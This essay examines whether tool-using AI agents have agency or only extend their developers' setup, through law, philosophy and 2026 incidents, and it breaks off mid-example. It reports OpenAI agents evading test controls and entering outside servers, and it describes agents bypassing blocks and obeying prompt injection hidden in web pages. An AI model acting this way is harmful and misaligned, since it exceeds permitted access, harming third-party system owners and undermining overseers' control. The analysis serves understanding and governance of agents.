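# Whether AI agents with network access and tools act on their own or only extend what their developers set up

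## What a tool-using AI agent is, and the two questions asked about it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which turn its text into actions such as searching the web, changing a file or making a payment. Companies sell agents for programming, office work and browsing, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used ones. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its systems had evaded technical controls during tests and compromised outside computers. Some of these belonged to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and tools, according to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* More disclosures followed, and some people took the incidents as evidence that AI systems had begun to act on their own. Others answered that the agents had only pursued goals and used means that their developers gave them.

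Calling a program an "agent" in the engineer's sense leaves open whether it has agency in the philosopher's sense. Philosophers use "agency" for the capacity to act, as opposed to merely behaving or serving as someone's instrument. Engineers use "agent" more loosely, and for years they disagreed about what it meant. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for definitions on Twitter, he received 211. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", but denied that such systems can form goals and intentions of their own, as people do.

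### From predicted text to action

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot open a file or run a command, so other software, which engineers call the harness, has to do that. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as everything the model needs but does not itself supply. Some authors call all or part of it the "scaffold".

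The model and the harness are linked by the tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness puts descriptions of the available tools into the text the model reads, and developers train models to produce calls in the right format. When the model outputs a call, the harness runs the matching program and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that "a proposal is not an executed action", because the harness can check a call, refuse it or hold it until a person approves.

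Suppose someone asks an agent for a table of Norway's population at the start of each of the last five years, using figures from the national statistics office. The harness gives the agent three tools, for searching the web, opening a page and saving a file.

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the request. The model produces a line or two of reasoning (its chain of thought) and then a call to the search tool with a suitable query. The harness runs the search and appends the results.
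2. The model now receives all the earlier text together with the search results. Its output is a call to open a page on the statistics office's website. The harness fetches the page and appends what it contains.
3. The figures are now in the text. The model produces a table and a call that saves it, and the harness writes the file and returns a short confirmation.
4. The model's next output is a message to the user that gives the name of the file and the source of the numbers. It contains no tool call, so the harness stops the loop.

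The stopping rule in the last turn is a common convention, and *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) carries it over from coding agents to robots. A harness may also stop earlier, for instance when the agent has used up its time or budget.

No person wrote the search query or chose the page in this example. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), notes that the harness keeps the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing going without human guidance. Guo and colleagues also use this cycle to distinguish an agent from a fixed automation script, which does not revise its behaviour when the observations change.

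That difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the statistics page in the second turn had returned an error or a login form, the harness would have appended that text like any other. The next output might have been a search for another source, a message that the figures were unavailable, or an attempt to get past the obstacle. An incident in June 2026 began with a similarly ordinary request. According to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, an OpenAI agent was researching public healthcare spending, ran into blocks, and ended up inside an Australian government website.

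Engineers describe all this with verbs normally used for people. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, says the model decides what to try and the harness decides whether it happens. Nobody takes "decides" literally for the harness, and the mechanics are the same whether or not one takes it literally for the model.

### What people supply, and which people

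Before the first turn of the loop, people have already put a good deal in place:

- Training gives the model its abilities and its habits. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model itself, so a tendency to carry on after a failure need not come from anything in the request.
- Someone sets a goal, in the example a table of five numbers. The immediate source can also be another program, because some systems have one model hand out tasks to others.
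- Standing instructions describe the agent's role and the limits on its conduct. They may prescribe each step or leave the method open.
- The tools fix which kinds of action are available at all. An agent with a full browser can do far more than one that can only query a single database.
- Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of permission) open accounts and services.
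- A network route determines which machines the agent's tools can reach. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems.
- A budget limits the time, the money or the number of turns.
- Safeguards include training to refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous output, approval steps and monitoring.

The list leaves out the steps the agent takes. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that people set the goals and provide the means, but that "agents ultimately decide how they'll get there". He also thinks that much apparent autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left in their instructions. Both sides of the dispute can accept his description, but they disagree about whether to call filling in those blanks the agent's own act or a result of what its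 makers put into it.

"People" covers several parties here. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three. The model developer trains the model, which broadly determines its capabilities and behaviour. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system, writes the standing instructions and connects the tools. The user starts a particular run and sets its goal. In the example, one company might have trained the model and another built the research assistant, while the user only typed a sentence.

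The white paper gives an example of how the powers of developers, deployers and users differ. A user who lives outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The deployer could have required approval before any purchase, and the user could have chosen not to let the assistant buy things. The airline could also have required human consent.

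The airline is a third party, which Shavit and colleagues define as someone outside these roles with whom the agent interacts. The term needs a wider meaning to cover the 2026 incidents, one that includes the owner of a system that an agent accesses uninvited. Unlike an airline selling tickets, an organisation whose closed server an agent enters has offered it nothing, and may not learn of the access for months. Live Science reports that OpenAI took almost three months to notify the Australian government.

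Shavit and colleagues note that one company can fill several roles at once. When a laboratory tests its own model, it is the developer, deployer and user, and it supplies every item on the list above. This is why people who argue about the incidents usually just say "the developers".

### Cybersecurity evaluations

Several of the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The evaluator gives the agent a task and a target, typically a practice system in a sandbox, and scores the result. Laboratories run these tests on their own models, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. They want to know what a model could do for an attacker, preferably before the public can use it.

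Safeguards interfere with that measurement. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may score near zero however skilled it is, because it refuses. Filters that cut off dangerous output have the same effect. An attacker might get around these safeguards, so evaluators remove or weaken them to test what the model can do without them. For a similar reason, a broader joint exercise on agents used "minimal guardrails to surface base safety issues", according to the AI Security Institute.

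Even when an agent's refusals have been removed for an evaluation, the instructions still limit which targets it may attack and which methods it may use. The sandbox is supposed to enforce those limits. Without refusals, keeping the agent within them depends more on the sandbox and on how clearly the instructions state them. Live Science reports that, after incidents in evaluations run by outside testers, OpenAI said it was reviewing when to permit internet access or reduced safeguards in such tests.

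People deliberately produced an agent that would attempt break-ins, so the attempts alone are weak evidence that it had any purpose of its own. But those people did not choose every target it attacked, and the fact that it did not refuse does not explain why it attacked one machine rather than another.

### Permission and agency

Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, denies that the agents acted on their own. He says that AI cannot think for itself or take independent actions, and that talk of rogue agents lets companies avoid responsibility. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that these systems lack agency because they cannot originate their own goals, although it notes that many people read the incidents as the emergence of real agency in advanced models. The extension reading is the view that the agents'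 conduct only carries forward goals, means and dispositions that developers supplied. The agency reading is the view that the conduct is the agent's own action, explained by what the agent represents and pursues.

Much of this argument mixes two questions. The question of permission is whether anyone with the right to allow the act did so. The question of agency is whether the system acted in the full sense in which people do. Higgins moves from agency to permission within a few paragraphs, first denying that AI can act independently and then adding that OpenAI's agents did not appear to be restricted from hacking into outside servers. If that is correct, it counts against OpenAI's precautions, but it has no bearing on whether the agents can act. It also doesn't show that anyone permitted the entry, since OpenAI could have failed to block it without authorizing it.

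Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority makes nearly the same distinction in its advice for companies that deploy agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions make available, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal. The distinction is useful to deployers because they can adjust both. But an agent may be able to do things it isn't permitted to do, and giving it more room to choose its steps doesn't settle whether it has agency.

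Four familiar cases show that the answers vary independently.

| | Exercise of agency | No exercise of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | An employee does her job | A thermostat turns on the heating |
| Not permitted | An employee embezzles from her firm | A computer worm copies itself into machines that nobody opened to it |

An employee doing her job pursues goals her employer chose, using its computer and passwords and following its rules, but she is still acting. So someone can be an agent even when another party permits what they do and supplies the goal and the equipment. A colleague who embezzles may have the same passwords. He doesn't break into anything, but what he does with the accounts is still forbidden, so a person can have access without having permission for everything the access lets them do.

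The thermostat also runs in a loop: it reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. Some computer scientists would call it an agent for that reason. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* quotes Stuart Russell as saying that his field has for decades "viewed all systems as agents", some of them very simple. If the word is used that broadly, the right-hand column is empty and there is no dispute, because everyone already grants that AI agents are agents in that sense. The table is based on the assumption that agency takes more than a feedback loop, and theories differ on how much more.

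A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from computer to computer. It can enter thousands of machines without their owners' permission, long after its author has stopped paying attention. Yet it runs a routine that the author wrote, and if that routine fails on some machine, the worm cannot devise another. Few people would say it has agency. Entering machines without permission therefore does not prove that a program has agency, even if it enters many of them and surprises its author.

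The extension reading in effect groups the AI agents of 2026 with the worm, and the agency reading groups them with the embezzler. Evidence that an entry was unauthorised fits both readings. Evidence about how the agent came to act as it did could separate them, such as whether it changed its method when circumstances changed and whether knowing about a limit affected its conduct. This evidence can also come from authorised work, because if an AI agent has agency when it enters a closed server, it probably had it an hour earlier when it was filling in a table of population figures as instructed.

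## Access that is granted, left open or seized

As with an employee, several sources determine what an AI agent may do, but the agent often has nobody to ask when they conflict. Tang and Saadé (2026) observe in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that agents act on delegated authority rather than direct instruction. What people want reaches an agent through its configuration, stated goals and permissions, each of which may change over time. Anyone checking whether an act was permitted has to know which of these to consult.

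### Four sets of actions

On any given run of an agent, four sets of actions matter:

- Its technical reach is everything it could in fact do, including what it could do by breaking a control. This depends on the model's skill and on the state of other people's systems as well as on the tools.
- Its configured access is everything it can do while every control works as someone set it, using only credentials that someone issued to this agent.
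- Its scope is the set of targets and methods that the task's instructions allow.
- The intended setup is what the developers meant the agent to be able to do, and what they meant it to do with that ability.

Here, a control is a mechanism put in place to stop an action, such as a password check or a firewall. An instruction in the prompt is not a control, because it can't block a forbidden call once the model outputs it. A columnist in SC Media makes the same distinction between telling an agent not to use the internet and building a network that prevents it from doing so.

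Any two of these sets can differ. Suppose the research assistant that fetched Norway's population figures works in an office and saves its tables on a shared drive. If a flaw in the sandbox lets it connect to machines that the settings block, its reach exceeds its configured access. If the user asked for official sources only but the assistant can open any newspaper's website, its reach exceeds its scope. If its developers planned for it to write tables but didn't notice that the model can also write and run programs, its reach exceeds the intended setup.

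The other three sets can differ even when nothing breaks. If the file tool can write anywhere on the drive but the instructions limit the assistant to one folder, its configured access is wider than its scope. If an administrator ticks the wrong box and gives it access to the payroll folder, that folder is part of its configured access but not of the intended setup. A user who types "delete the old files" may mean only drafts, but the words also cover the archive, so the scope is wider than the intention.

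Four kinds of access follow from these differences.

| | Do the controls, working as set, let the agent through on its own credentials? | Did someone with the right to do so mean to give this access? | Does the use fit what the access was for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted access, used as meant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Off-purpose use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access left open | Yes | No | Does not arise |
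| Seized access | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

The table has no column for instructions. Instructions are usually the evidence of what access was granted for, but where their wording differs from the intention, the table follows the intention. An assistant that deleted the archive would have used its access for an unintended purpose without disobeying anyone. Whether an agent broke a rule it was given should be recorded separately, because an agent can respond to a stated rule but not to a wish that nobody expressed.

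One view is that agents only extend what their developers set up, using means the developers supplied. Developers do supply granted access, even when the agent uses it for a purpose they didn't intend. They supply access left open only in the sense that they failed to close it. Nobody gives an agent the access it seizes, although the skill it uses to seize it still came from training. These differences don't settle whether the agent has agency, because a computer worm, which has none, can also seize access.

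### The second owner

A developer can permit an agent to use the developer's own network, but only the owner of another server can permit the agent to enter it. The table therefore needs to be filled in separately for each owner, and the answers can differ. Suppose developers give an agent an open internet connection and it guesses the password to another company's server. The developers granted access to the connection, though the agent may have used it for something they didn't intend, and the agent seized access to the server.

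An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and then reads a public encyclopedia has seized access from its developers, but it uses only what the encyclopedia's publisher grants to everyone. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's models crossed boundaries set by both OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026).

In 2016, before AI agents existed, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that users' permission was not enough to authorise Power Ventures, a rival of Facebook, to access Facebook with logins they had willingly shared. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that the company needed authorisation both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it on its servers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that the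 access became unauthorised when Power Ventures continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop.

In 2026 the same court considered a case about an AI agent, the assistant in a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account, with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. A district court sided with Amazon in March, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon.

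The judges were deciding who counts as "whoever" in a 1986 statute when they called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Supporters of the extension reading might welcome that description, but the judges expressly declined to set general rules for AI agents. Stockopedia reports that one of them had wondered aloud at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The judges didn't need to answer that question to rule on access.

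The ruling also depended on where the software ran. Cooley's lawyers warn that the outcome could change if a company's own servers communicated directly with the website. Moving a model from a laptop to a data centre would not alter how it picks a product, so a test based on location can't measure agency. The judges remarked that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The assistant does depend on the user, but the servers presumably run the model, in which case its reliance on them is only one part of the agent relying on another.

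### Five invented cases

Suppose a company accidentally publishes an internal file that contains a key to its customer database. An agent looking for code examples opens the file and then logs in with the key. Reading the file is access left open. Logging in is seized access, even though the agent broke nothing, because the company issued the key to someone else. The definition classifies the use of a credential by whom the owner issued it to, not by how easily others can find it. A company that posts a guest password in its lobby, for example, has issued it to every visitor.

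Suppose that developers run several agents on one job and let all of them write to a shared folder for finished results. The agents start leaving messages for one another in it. This is off-purpose use, because the developers gave the agents write access only to store results. If the folder had been writable only because of a default setting that nobody had checked, the same messages would count as access left open. The agents do the same thing in both cases and only the developers' intentions differ, so we can't learn anything about the agents from the classification here.

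A harder case is a public records page that rejects an agent's request and then accepts a reworded one. If the page rejected the request only because a date was in the wrong format, the agent has used granted access as the page's owner intended. If the records office had set the page to withhold that information, the rejection was a control and the agent has seized access by getting around it. Even a control that is easy to get around counts, because the definition depends on whether someone put the mechanism there to stop this action. The agent may be unable to tell which kind of rejection it met, which matters a great deal for judging the agent but doesn't change what the records office permitted.

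Some rules exist only in the prompt. Developers may tell an agent not to use the internet but leave a working connection, which the agent then uses. This would be seized access if an instruction counted as a control, but it does not, and nothing else blocked the agent. If the developers kept the connection for software updates, the agent used it for something other than its intended purpose. If they believed the connection was closed, they left it open. Either way, the developers did not permit the use, because their instruction ruled it out.

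Other rules exist only in a firewall. Suppose the instructions don't mention the internet, the firewall blocks it, and the agent finds a way past. The agent has seized access, because the developers expressed the rule through the firewall. The same is true if the user told the agent to consult the statistics office's website and the firewall blocked that site by mistake. The agent still bypassed a control. Scope covers methods as well as targets, and the user's request to fetch a page didn't include permission to get past whatever blocked it. If the agent had found the same figures on a site that the firewall allows, it would have used granted access.

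### Gates and purposes: *Van Buren v. United States*

Lawyers have disagreed more sharply about off-purpose use than about other kinds of access, and the main American decision on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database for about $5,000, which a man offered him as part of an FBI operation. He ran the search on his patrol-car computer with his own valid credentials, although his department had trained him not to search the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

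The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The second offence covers a person who has permission to use a computer and uses it to obtain information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". Much of the case depended on the word "so", which Justice Barrett, for a majority of six, took to mean "by using a computer that he may access". In her example, a person who has access to Folder Y but not Folder X breaks this law by getting information from Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason. Under the government's reading, an employee could lawfully open Folder Y in the morning to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor.

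In the majority's view, both offences depend on a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry into whether a person can enter a system, or a part of it. Barrett found support in the statute's history, since the 1984 version mentioned the purpose of access and Congress later removed those words. She added that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who check sports scores at work against company policy, and would let guilt depend on whether an employer happened to phrase its policy as a limit on access or on use.

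Justice Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, argued that what a person is entitled to do always depends on the circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Someone who may draw water from a neighbour's spring for himself trespasses if he enters to fetch it for someone the neighbour has turned away. Thomas also applied the image of the gate to an employee who may normally log in from outside the office. If her employer tells her not to do so in a country with untrustworthy networks, the gate is down while she is there. He thought the majority's test also gave odd results. Under that test, an employee who plays solitaire from a games folder that her employer has banned commits a crime, but one who deletes every file minutes before resigning might not.

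Under the majority's test, an agent that uses granted access for an unapproved purpose does not commit an access violation under the Act, however harmful the use, but under the dissent's test it does. Neither side thought that anyone had permitted Van Buren's search, and Barrett wrote that it "plainly flouted" his department's policy. Such use is therefore unpermitted on either view, and the justices disagreed about whether this law should treat it like a break-in.

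In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technological limits can lower a gate or whether contracts and policies can do so too. The question therefore remains open for a rule that exists only in an AI agent's prompt. Another footnote connects the gate with authentication, the check on whether a user's credentials let him proceed. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this suggests that the whole inquiry might rest on that check. That reading fits the verdict on the published key, since a credential is supposed to open the gate for the person the owner issued it to.

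The dissenters' idea still holds in the older law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Wu draws on that law to argue that delegated authority extends only as far as its purpose, so a company whose software uses a customer's session for the company's own ends exceeds the authority the customer gave it. Neither test by itself makes an agent's entry a crime, because the Act also requires knowledge or intent, which Alston & Bird expect to be hard to prove where nobody anticipated what the agent did.

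### The confused deputy

Unlike Van Buren, who knew that he was misusing his access, a program can misuse access without knowing anything. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory with some of the company's own files, including its billing records. The engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory.

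Users could tell the compiler where to put an optional debugging report. One user gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records with the debugging report.

Hardy found no faulty line of code to blame. The part of the compiler that wrote the report was correct until the engineers added the new permission. The problem was that the compiler held authority from both the company and the user and couldn't keep the two apart. It needed the company's authority to write statistics and the user's to write the report, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had enough authority from any source.

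The compiler used the access it was granted for a purpose that access wasn't meant for, and few people would call that agency. Hardy wrote of what the compiler "intends", but as a convenient way to describe its two jobs. So misusing legitimate authority is no better evidence of agency than breaking into a machine.

AI agents can be confused in the same way. They often hold a user's passwords alongside permissions from the company that deployed them, and they read text written by strangers. A web page might contain a hidden line telling any visiting agent to send its user's files to a certain address, and the agent could obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Tang and Saadé rank it among the most immediate concerns for organisations that use agents. The security company Semgrep, in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), expects agents to make confused deputies much more common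 across the web.

In such a case an outsider picked the target, as a user picked the billing file at Tymshare. In other cases the target first appears in the agent's own chain of thought. Hardy's compiler could not have produced a target this way, because it wrote only where its authors or its user directed it. A supporter of the extension reading can still trace the choice back to training. But investigators who know where the target came from can at least tell whether the agent was a confused deputy or its behavior needs a different explanation.

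Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the report file, and the company gives it another for the statistics. The compiler no longer has a general permission that a user can exploit to damage the billing records, and a user without a capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the result as "least privilege by construction".

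Least privilege means that a program should hold only the access its task requires. The columnist in SC Media applies it to AI agents as "just-enough, just-in-time" access that expires when the task ends. Under this principle, the research assistant would be allowed to read certain websites and write to one folder until it has saved the table. Shrinking configured access towards the scope leaves less open by accident and less for the agent to misuse.

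The principle has limits, though. An agent that defeats a control can get beyond the access it holds, however little that is. The principle also doesn't help when the same permission can be used properly or improperly. Van Buren needed the licence-plate database for his work, and a setting that let him run proper searches would also have let him run the improper one he was paid to do. For that reason the columnist also recommends monitoring whether an agent is still doing the job its owner authorised.

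### Whether "the system let me" amounts to permission

A person who wanders into the wrong part of a computer system may argue that the system allowed it. This is a serious argument on the public internet, where owners express their wishes through what their servers will and won't return, and visitors rely on those responses. Ordinary browsing would be impossible if visitors needed explicit permission for each page. Eric Goldman, who hosts the blog on which McCarthy wrote, worries that contractual barriers would expose people to legal risk unless they checked their permission for every service they visit. The argument may be even stronger for an AI agent, because it may have only the server's responses to guide it in the middle of a run. Owners can also block access, usually with little effort.

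An objection is that only people give permission, and a mechanism can let an act through when nobody has agreed to it. Tymshare's operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file, though nobody at the company wanted that. If an act were permitted whenever a system let it through, no successful entry could be unauthorised.

A defender can avoid that absurdity by counting only the access a system allows when it works as its owner configured it. That rules out seized access, but it still treats an administrator's mistake as consent, as with the payroll folder. There, the agent's user could claim at most that the agent had reason to think it was allowed to use the folder. That may be a good excuse, but it doesn't mean the folder's owner agreed to the access.

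Access that is left open is evidence that an agent has permission to use it, but does not itself grant permission. The evidence is strong when the owner has clearly opened a page to everyone, and much weaker when an instruction or a refusal suggests otherwise. If the agent defeated a control to get in, its access is no evidence of permission.

In Amazon's case, the customers' passwords still worked, but Amazon had objected to the assistant and then tried to block it. The assistant allegedly disguised itself to get through. Wu discounts the block because it restricted the customer's choice of software but left her right to enter intact. Goldman asks why the law shouldn't back a preference that Amazon had expressed so clearly, though he also expects website owners to claim more control than they should have. If the allegation is true, then by the definitions used here the assistant used access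 that the customer had granted and seized access from Amazon, whether or not the CFAA applies.

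## Agency as the flexible pursuit of a goal

Many philosophers and computer scientists think that, roughly, a system has agency if it pursues a goal and changes its methods when they stop working.

### Beliefs, desires and prediction

Philosophers of action usually start from the standard conception of agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action that mental states such as goals can explain. A woman opens an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it is raining. If the wind blows her hat off, nothing she wants or believes explains that, so losing the hat isn't something she does.

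Most versions add that beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the behaviour in the right way. Suppose a man wants to smash his vase for the insurance money, and the thought makes his hands shake so much that he drops it. His desire caused the vase to break, but he didn't break it intentionally, because the desire didn't guide his hands. This condition matters for language models, which often write out a plan before they call a tool. If the model would have made the same call whatever plan it wrote, the plan doesn't explain the call.

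Applying the standard conception to AI agents also requires a view of what beliefs and desires are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss several theories using the example of Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. A language model plans each resident's day from a short backstory and a growing file of memories. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went to see all the others, invited them, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plan.

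Dispositionalists, who identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to act or think in certain ways, can say that this resident wanted the party. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition doesn't depend on where a disposition came from, so it can apply even if a person wrote the goal into the backstory or the model was only playing a part.

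Other theories are less favourable. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in his account of belief, so a system without consciousness could only be a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, a system that feels nothing has no desires. Representationalists require suitable structures inside the believer, so for them behaviour alone can't show that a system has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini still conclude that almost all the theories they examine allow language agents to have beliefs and desires.

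Smallville may be an unusually easy case, because its designers stored the residents' beliefs and goals as sentences and programmed how the system uses them. The research assistant that looked up Norway's population has only a request at the top of a long text. A representationalist might care about that difference, but a dispositionalist would not.

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses what the system was built to do, and the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

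In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account of Dennett, a system qualifies only if the intentional stance explains it better than the other stances do. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because saying that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report this adds nothing to what we know from its construction. The design stance is much less helpful for explaining the research assistant. Someone who knew only that a language model predicts the next token couldn't guess which page the assistant would open after an error message, but someone who knew it was looking for population figures might. In principle, a person who could calculate every step of the network would have no need to mention goals, but the same is true of a human brain.

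### Seven capacities

One system can be more of an agent than another in some ways and less in others. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), therefore gives each system a profile of seven capacities instead of a single rank. It discusses a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room, starts up periodically to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. The paper's definitions extend easily to a thermostat and the research assistant.

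| Capacity | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the surroundings, itself and its options | A temperature reading and a set point | A map and a dust reading | Text about the task, the tools and the results so far |
| Goal-directedness | One fixed goal | One fixed goal | Whatever the request states, plus subgoals it forms on the way |
| Expectation: assigning value to available actions | None | Very little | Can compare likely results in its reasoning, unevenly |
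| Decision-making | On or off, by a fixed rule | When to start and stop, and where to go | Which tool to use and what to put in the call |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | Periodic checks of the floor | Plans of many steps, which it can revise |
| Learning from unexpected results | None | Updates its map | Uses results within a run, usually without changing the model |
| Autonomy: using the other capacities without outside control | High, but it has few to use | High, within one narrow job | Varies with the approvals and limits in the harness |

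The last row shows why the word "autonomous" can mislead. A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it, so running unsupervised is very weak evidence of agency. Independence matters more in a system that also plans and learns, because more of what happens depends on the system's own processing.

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the vacuum is an agent in some sense, provided we keep its limitations in mind. A particle of dust drifting around the same room might follow a similar path, they point out, but only the vacuum uses outside information and its own resources to get something done. They also observe that people still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, which are mostly free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. On their account, this limits their agency without removing it. Other accounts are stricter and require an agent to have goals of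 its own.

### The adaptation test

A profile lists capacities but gives no way to check for them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit has a reason for its choice, and would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe has no such reason, and wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

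In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares, and the cheese is probably on the right. The ice underfoot makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter could move the cheese to the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way more than half the time. If the mouse learns of the change, either directly or over repeated trials, and sets off in the other direction, its choice of direction counts as a decision. If the mouse couldn't detect the change, its failure to respond wouldn't show whether its choice was a decision.

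Unlike a fixed script, the research assistant can change what it does when its usual action stops producing the usual result. An office might run a script every January that downloads the Norwegian population table from a particular address. If the statistics office moves the table, the script requests the old address, receives an error and stops, and it would do the same if run again. The assistant receives the same error as part of its input text, and its next call may be a search for the table's new location.

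A programmer could add a line that tries a second address when the first one fails. The script would then cope with a changed address, but not with a change the programmer hadn't foreseen, such as the office replacing the table with a search form. A single successful adjustment is therefore weak evidence that the goal is guiding a system's behaviour. To show that, the system would have to adjust to a range of changes, including some that nobody prepared it for. A computer worm would fail this test for the same reason as the script.

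The method can also distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. Kenton and colleagues do this by stopping the means from affecting the supposed end. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the state of the ice. Similarly, if the assistant keeps trying to log in to a records site, investigators could arrange for it to receive the figures whether or not it logs in, and make sure it knows this. If it then stops trying, the login was only a means to the figures. If it still works out new ways to log in, something other than the figures explains its behaviour.

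Many trained systems fail the test if it is applied strictly. An ordinary thermostat fails because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat passes only when considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the policy no longer changes once training ends.

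The numbers that make up a language model are usually frozen during a run too, so one could argue that the assistant has a single fixed policy for responding to text, and that an error message is just another input. But the text includes the results of the assistant's own earlier actions, so it can discover that an action has stopped working, much as the mouse does over repeated trials. Van Duijn and colleagues' definition requires agents to use this kind of feedback from the world to adapt their policy. The assistant passes that test whenever it changes course during a run, unless only a change to the underlying model counts as adaptation. In that case the assistant fails, and the agency belongs to a larger system that includes its training.

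### A measure of goal-directedness

The adaptation test gives a yes or a no for each decision. MacDermott and colleagues instead turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a particular goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, and the other is blind guessing. The score is the amount by which the assumption of a goal improves on guessing:

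MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is a decision and n is the number of options at that decision. π\* is a prediction based on the goal, and π\*(D | observations) is the probability it gives to the option the system took, given what the system could observe. There is a separate prediction for each level of success at the goal, and each is as random as that level allows, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The sum Σ runs over all decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behavior, and "max" selects the prediction that fits best.

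Suppose the assistant can choose among four websites, and only one has the figures it needs. Over many runs, it opens that site 90% of the time and each of the other three about 3.3% of the time.

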